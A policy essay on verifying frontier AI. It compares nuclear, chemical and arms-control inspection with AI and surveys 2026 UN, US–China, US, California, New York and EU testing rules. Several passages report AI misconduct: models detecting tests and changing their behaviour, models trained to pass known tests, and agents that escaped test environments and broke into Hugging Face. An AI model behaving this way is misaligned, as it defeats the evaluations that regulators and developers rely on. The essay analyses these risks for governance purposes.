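Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once, so a plant that ships 2 kg of plutonium has 2 kg less. A developer that sends its model weights to someone else keeps its own copy, so an inventory of weights looks the same before and after a theft. The largest models reach terabytes, which may make copying somewhat easier to notice, but a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move a two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes. Monthly checks, the IAEA's traditional goal for plutonium, would be far too slow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it discovers a banned training run after someone has copied the model.

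Inspectors also know how dangerous a given amount of plutonium is. The IAEA can express all the material under its safeguards in significant quantities, and the total was more than 200,000 around 2020. The size of a file of model weights is not a similar measure of danger, since two models of the same size can differ enormously in what they can do. A model can also become more dangerous if someone gives it a web browser, finds better prompts or trains it further. Inspectors therefore have to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The result applies only to the model as they tested it, with those tools and prompts.

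Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that such tests can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Rost adds that an inspector must be as capable as the model, a requirement that does not apply to inspectors counting centrifuges. The first claim is right, but the second goes too far, because an examiner who could never break into a computer network can still see that a model has done it. A failed test is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the examiner may not have known how to draw it out, or the model may have detected the test and changed its behaviour. This last problem does not arise when inspectors weigh uranium, because being inspected does not change its weight.

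Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit and still not know whether the limit addresses the danger. Even a perfect test would leave that question open, whereas physicists had answered the equivalent question for plutonium before the first inspection.

Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can use enrichment levels to distinguish nuclear uses, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5% and weapons typically use about 90%. AI has no equivalent scale, since the same model may help a programmer repair a security flaw and help an intruder exploit it. A person can misuse a model just by asking it a different question, whereas a state that diverts uranium has to move it or process it further. An AI inspector would therefore need to examine who can use the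 model and how well its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, resist attempts to bypass them.

AI inspection rules would also have to keep up with rapid technical change. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The IAEA approved its model safeguards agreement in 1971 and the main addition to it 26 years later, enough time for at least 13 such cycles. This comparison slightly understates the agency's flexibility, because it also changed its working rules in between, as it did for plant designs in 1992. An AI treaty could have the same flexibility if it fixed the duty to accept tests and left their content to a technical document that experts can revise.

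### Inspecting the inputs

Chips, data centres and power supplies are physical, even though models are not. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers only training on thousands of specialised chips, and concludes that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying it to a level that nuclear negotiators have handled before. For example, governments might not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Rough calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear material.

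Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments setting up a limited system early, with the authority to expand it. Starting with a limited system follows the nuclear pattern, in which every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, which is encouraging, but there are few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered cheating would not appear in the record.

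The chip supply chain also helps. As of 2023, Taiwan's TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel were its only rivals. A registry could therefore start with a handful of factories, much as nuclear controls concentrate on enrichment plants. But China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, so this concentration may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the hardware needed for treaty verification is at least six to eight years away. By then, governments could have lost the power to make every manufacturer adopt it.

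Input controls also measure only the computing that went into a model. Daley treats training compute as a warning sign, useful because a large run is visible before the model is finished. It becomes less reliable as developers train more efficiently, or let a finished model use more computing on each answer, which can add abilities without a new training run. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, that hardware controls may no longer contain the risk once a model's weights are public. Inspecting chips can help an inspectorate find the models it should test, but not determine what those models can do.

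### The closer parallel in chemistry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects an ordinary industry. Its treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. According to *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, member states must allow regular inspections of sites that might make chemical weapons, their ingredients or any chemical with both peaceful and military uses. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Current Challenges Posed by Chemical Weapons* explains that these industrial inspections are a growing part of the OPCW's work because members have destroyed all their declared weapons.

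The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists according to risk. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, but manufacturers now need it to make plastics, so it is on the list with the lightest controls. Countries must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and routine inspections start above 200 tonnes. The convention also bans holding any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Both ideas suit AI. Duties could increase with the scale of training, and a general ban could cover dangerous uses that nobody had thought to list.

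Chemical inspection has trouble keeping up too. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. The lists did not cover Novichok agents until June 2020, 27 months later. The 1997 procedures have largely held up, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues say, but a 27-month delay would exceed even their longest estimate of an AI development cycle.

They also contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast understates how similar chemical and AI inspection are, since many chemical plants could also make either civilian products or weapons. The larger difference is in the evidence, because a chemist can identify sarin in a sample from a pesticide factory, whatever else the factory makes.

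Under the convention, a government can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that inspections need this kind of narrow measurement. It works in a chemical plant because residues remain in the pipes even when the computers are logged off. In a data centre, most of the evidence is in the computers, so a host that could log them off could hide nearly everything.

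Challenge inspections also require a government willing to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to request them when the suspected state has a powerful patron. Their proposed AI organisation would copy the OPCW's institutions, but it would monitor computing continuously and use site visits as a backstop. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. Someone would still have to define "unusual" so that legitimate surges in computing, such as those after a successful product launch, did not trigger inspections.

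Testing a frontier model requires very close inspection of a single item, and older treaties suggest that this kind of access will be the hardest to obtain. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. International bodies ran only 21% of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge checks, so states seem to value a neutral inspector when they suspect cheating. However, these bodies tended to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other looked more closely at individual items.

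*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.7. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, scored 18.8. On average, treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher, but the political conditions of the negotiation explained the exceptions better than the danger did. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure how demanding the provisions are, not how many violations inspectors caught. Still, the paper plausibly concludes that reporting duties and agreed triggers for inspection would carry over to AI more easily than access to a company's systems and training data.

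The table compares the main steps of nuclear inspection with their nearest AI counterparts.

| Inspection step | Nuclear practice | AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States report their nuclear material and plants | Companies report chips, data centres and large training runs | An international body that can demand the reports |
| Design check | Inspectors compare a plant with its declared layout | Inspectors check how a data centre's chips are connected | Confidence that new training methods will not change what the layout allows |
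| Accounting | Inspectors balance kilograms received, shipped and in stock | A registry tracks every advanced chip | A way to account for copies of weights |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium | A limit on training compute | A stable link between compute and danger |
| Measurement | Inspectors weigh, scan and sample the material | Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations | A test that can prove a capability is absent |
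| Seals and cameras | Devices show whether anyone has disturbed the material | Devices record what the chips have computed | Proven devices that keep the model confidential |
| Search for secret activity | Inspectors look for particles and study satellite images | Analysts study power use, chip purchases and insiders' reports | A lasting physical trace of secret training |
| Timely warning | Inspections roughly match the time needed to make bomb components | Monitors raise an alarm during training | Time to respond once someone has copied the weights |

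## Why governments have not agreed on an international inspectorate

The IAEA opened in 1957, four years before it had rules for inspecting even a small reactor. Governments can therefore create an inspectorate before its methods are ready, so the technical gaps in AI inspection do not by themselves explain why AI has none. The larger reason is that the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, have not agreed to one.

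### The proposal since 2023

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict release. They suggested that companies could first follow such rules voluntarily and that individual countries could then enforce them.

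That June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI the next month, and China and the United States described different dangers. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against its use to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

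These early supporters had a comparison but no detailed plan. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supplied one for an International AI Agency. It would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies kept to them, and share the benefits of AI, a combination copied from the IAEA's Statute. It would grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, evaluate the next generation of frontier models.
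2. The institutes share data and methods.
3. Governments turn the agreed methods into common standards at regular AI summits.
4. Monitors check whether companies have published and followed the policies they promised.
5. Auditors make trial visits to data centres.

The order is sensible because governments would work together for years before having to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. To make countries join, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. A chip embargo should be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear export-control lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

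But the threat of an embargo works only on countries that need to import chips. It puts no pressure on the United States, whose companies design the leading ones, and China is building its own supply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, an embargo would still put some pressure on China for now.

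In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive alternative, an International AI Organisation that would certify countries, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits how well governments supervise air safety. Its auditors would examine a country's regulator and might never enter a laboratory. Governments could accept this more easily, but they would have to trust a rival government to supervise companies it wants to see succeed.

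### Three objections and Belfield's replies

Critics of the IAEA comparison argue that the main powers agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply the missing evidence. Wasil is less confident, because the bombing of Japan made the nuclear danger plain, whereas experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI would cause a catastrophe.

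Belfield was right that evidence would accumulate. By September 2026 many heads of government were citing AI systems that had escaped safety tests and broken into real computers. However, the reply depends on agreement about the danger leading to agreement on control. But in 1946 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, and Baruch's plan still failed.

The second objection is that AI is intangible software. Belfield concedes that finished models are intangible but points out that training them takes enormous physical resources, and projects that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. This is a good reason to inspect data centres, but inspection doesn't help once someone has copied the weights. Belfield also acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training over many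 sites.

Belfield disputes the charge that the IAEA has already failed, arguing that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. Its detection of North Korea's false declaration supports the point about monitoring. Wasil's cases concern what happens after detection. Sanctions pushed Iran into a deal that took effect in 2016 and gave inspectors extensive access, but the United States withdrew two years later. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the chemical weapons inspectorate did not then open an official investigation.

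Belfield's defence of the IAEA is strongest when applied to smaller states that the great powers want to restrain. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would report violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. Wasil would still accept an imperfect agreement, since even one that later collapsed could give safety research more time.

### The call by 21 countries

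On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included German chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*).

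The signatories want pre-release testing to be mandatory for AI companies, and they want the companies to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They worded their request for an inspectorate more cautiously, asking UN members to build on what exists and "consider" a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

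The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so most of the inspections the signatories want would take place in countries that have not asked for them. The signatories could still require testing before a model is sold in their own markets, which would give them some influence over American and Chinese companies. They could not use market rules to examine a model that a company keeps for internal use abroad.

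### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency that month and convened ministers on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would make it a matter of international security and therefore within the Council's remit. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community had to regulate AI as it had regulated the atom.

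The company heads who spoke asked for more international oversight than the American government would accept. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This is close to an inspectorate's job, although Amodei could propose such systems without settling who would run them.

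Altman called for common ways to measure capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing warnings. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," he told the Council (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Licensing would require developers to get permission, whereas Altman's common measurements could leave the decision to the company.

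Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global structure and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", and that America wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. A year earlier he had said that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

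China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its AI technology. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him warning of a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and of unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". He also urged countries to promote open-source models, the form in which Chinese companies release much of their work. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) points out that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, so its missing signature does not mean that it shares the American objection. But a government can support shared rules at the UN without offering to open its own laboratories to inspectors.

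Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put AI at the centre of discussions at the G20, a group of large economies, when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement. That may help to explain why Britain stayed out of the 21-country statement, since a broker has reason not to join a group that excludes the United States and China.

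### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials had meanwhile been holding their own AI talks, which Xinhua described as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

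The two governments described the arrangement in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", while the Chinese one announces an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

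The difference in names may be harmless, but a channel for incidents also needs an agreed meaning of "incident". One government might report only an attack that causes damage, while the other expects a warning whenever a model escapes a test. Public statements do not settle who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The announced commitment gives neither side a right to examine the model involved. Its nearest nuclear parallel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which let leaders communicate in a crisis but did not provide for verification.

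A hotline can still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick warning from the United States could persuade China that no government had ordered the attack. But China would have to take the American government's word for it, which it would be less likely to do if trust between the two governments were low.

Bessent expected the next talks to go somewhat further. On 10 November he said that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, their experts could begin to agree on what makes a good test without showing each other their models. This resembles the second phase of Belfield's plan, except that Belfield expected it to start among allies.

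Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no mechanism for either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", which Xinhua's report does not mention. It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place as a separate session.

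Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The promise matters, but outsiders would struggle to check it because the decisions it covers are made inside a military command. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump also told other leaders that the United States would not allow anything "to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". In Anadolu's Turkish translation (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation. Only the "globalist" wording would leave room for strict American rules, but both versions rule out an international inspectorate.

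### What the UN bodies can do

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review existing research and publish an annual report. Under its mandate, the panel must inform policy without prescribing any. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting at which governments, companies and other groups exchange views. Both mandates exclude military uses.

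Neither body can demand a company's documents, enter a laboratory, order a test or penalise anyone. The panel is more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, than the IAEA. The panel can still publish awkward facts, as it did in September 2026 when it described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. But it depends on others to disclose such events or allow research on them.

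The European Union told the first full Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 that it valued the panel because governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and needed a factual baseline (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). It said it would judge the Dialogue by the clarity it brought and by participants' willingness to keep working together. These aims are modest, but an inspectorate would eventually need a shared account of the risk, and the panel is one of the few places where American, Chinese and other scientists can write one.

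Interest at the UN has grown quickly. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The center suggests the UN's processes might eventually connect the work of like-minded countries with the US–China arrangement. But either UN body would need a new decision by member states before it could inspect anything.

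### What the leading states would give up

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the nuclear powers' arsenals from inspection, but an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the countries that lead in AI, because they have the models worth testing. Their governments would bear most of the burden of inspection, while other countries would gain much of the protection.

The Trump administration gives several reasons for refusing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese influence over them is growing. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* describes the administration's alternative as spreading American technology so widely that its standards become the world's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also argues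 that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The security argument is somewhat persuasive when the threat is a hostile government, but much less so when it is an accident at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, and a longer lead over China would not have stopped them, though an outside test might have. Washington would still run the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe, because Chinese staff in an inspectorate could learn the weaknesses of American models.

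Chinese officials say that they fear exclusion by a bloc of technologically advanced countries. They prefer the UN, where China has a veto in the Security Council and many developing countries as partners. They also have a reason to distrust chip inspections. A full international inventory of China's chips would help prevent secret training, but it would also show the US government where its export controls had failed. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in rented data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the meeting.

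Commercial competition creates a similar suspicion. When Altman and Amodei ask for common standards, a smaller rival can reasonably wonder whether the rules will suit companies that already have large safety teams. Belfield proposes regulating only the largest training runs, whose developers can afford the cost. That protects a university or a small start-up, but not a new company about to reach the frontier. Strict testing could also hurt open-source developers more than others, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters after a bad result, while a developer that publishes the weights can't rely on users to keep the filters. China promotes open-source models as its approach, so such a rule would affect national strategy as well as individual companies.

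Other governments worry about who gets to use the technology. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models after an American export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that users in the Netherlands and the rest of Europe had lost access because of this decision, which Europe had no say in and could not appeal. An international agency could make access part of the agreement, as the IAEA did with nuclear technology, and Belfield's plan includes this.

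The United States and China each offer AI to other countries without requiring them to join an inspection system. The United States wants to export American models and chips, while China promotes models that anyone can download. A country can accept both offers, so a new agency would have to provide something more to persuade it to join, such as guaranteed access that no single government could withdraw. Only the countries that control the technology could honour such a guarantee.

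Disagreement about the size of the risk makes these burdens harder to accept. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", although he added that its bad elements needed careful management. A government with this view can support a hotline, which demands little and does not restrict its companies. It would have to expect much greater harm before letting foreign officials test those companies' models.

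Britain will make the next serious attempt to reach agreement during its G20 presidency. Unlike the 21 signatories, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block a text. Britain therefore has a better chance of securing agreement on how to test models than on who may enter a company to test them. National regulators could use common testing standards without waiting for an international inspectorate. OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar order in 2023.

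## What testing before release the law requires today

Most governments do not require anyone to test a frontier model before release, so few existing laws could incorporate a common testing standard. China requires a test before a company releases an AI service to the public, but the test mainly concerns what content the model will produce. The European Union (EU) requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and leaves most of that work to them. California requires large developers to publish and follow safety procedures, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government and Britain rely on voluntary agreements with companies.

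Five questions help in comparing these rules:

1. Is testing mandatory?
2. Must someone outside the company do it?
3. When does it have to happen?
4. What access do the testers get?
5. Can anyone stop a release?

A government can require testing before release and still have no inspection if companies test their own models and outsiders cannot check the results.

### The federal review in the United States

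Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary review (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

A classified benchmarking process measures what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary review, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that operators of power grids or banks, for example, can strengthen their defences.

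Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model. Many reports, including Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If a company gives officials access on 1 March, its partners on 31 March and the public on 30 April, the officials have the model for 30 days before the partners and 60 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

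The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not reach the threshold. The finished framework may be broader. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant but leaves the company less time to fix what the testers find.

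Open models are exempt, although testing them before release matters most because nobody can undo their release. This excludes most of the leading Chinese models, but Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer anyway. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about this.

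Outsiders cannot confirm any of this, because the White House has not published the framework. It finalised the text in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), published on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had seen it. Developers could train their models to pass a known test, which is a good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret but does not explain why the definitions and procedure are secret too. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outside experts can catch its errors.

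A civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. No American law guarantees testers this level of access.

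But agreements like these are easy to change. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials have also told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carry out the June order. Testing can continue without the reports, but other governments and the public cannot learn from it.

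The order rules out using its review as a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a licence without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. In practice, officials have had more influence than these legal limits suggest. In June they asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

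The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The think tank, which is critical of Trump, points out that OpenAI had just seen export controls force two Anthropic models off the market. That pressure was real, but a licensing system would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal, and OpenAI had neither. A future administration could also stop asking.

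The voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These arrangements may still change. According to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026), in October a task force under Jay Clayton, a former head of the US securities regulator, was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

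### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, and how it considers the risk and the steps taken to reduce it before releasing the model or using it extensively internally.

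SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, through certain causes. These include expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. This definition is much closer to what an AI inspectorate would look for than the purely cyber benchmark in Washington.

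Testing is mandatory only indirectly, because the state does not prescribe any test but a company must carry out those it promises in its framework. By the time of release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators appears to satisfy that last duty by saying so. The law does not specify what access an evaluator should get.

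The company may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, normally every three months. The office has no power under SB 53 to run its own tests or delay a release. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company covered by these duties.

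In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues examine how to put the law into practice. They see its main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their reasons, and public bodies then check those claims. They argue that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape California's system for years.

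Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen the people and organisations that can evaluate models, and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They are right to call SB 53 a first step. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but so far it does less to ensure that anyone can verify what companies say. An official who reads only a company's summary would struggle to detect a false statement.

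SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53 in that it would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended version omits this ban.

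The version of New York's law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 largely follows California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York lets the company decide whether an outsider tests the model and whether a bad result delays the release.

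### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

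Article 55 does not set a date for the evaluation or require anyone outside the company to take part. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but does not create duties, calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market. It allows either internal or independent external testing.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models. They must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, with a recommended minimum of 20 business days in most cases. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each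 model, normally before release.

The Code allows two exceptions to external testing. A company can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. This makes sense for a small update and should rarely apply to a model with new abilities, but the company is the first to judge which it has built. A company can also skip external testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so a shortage of evaluators could excuse the companies whose models most need external testing.

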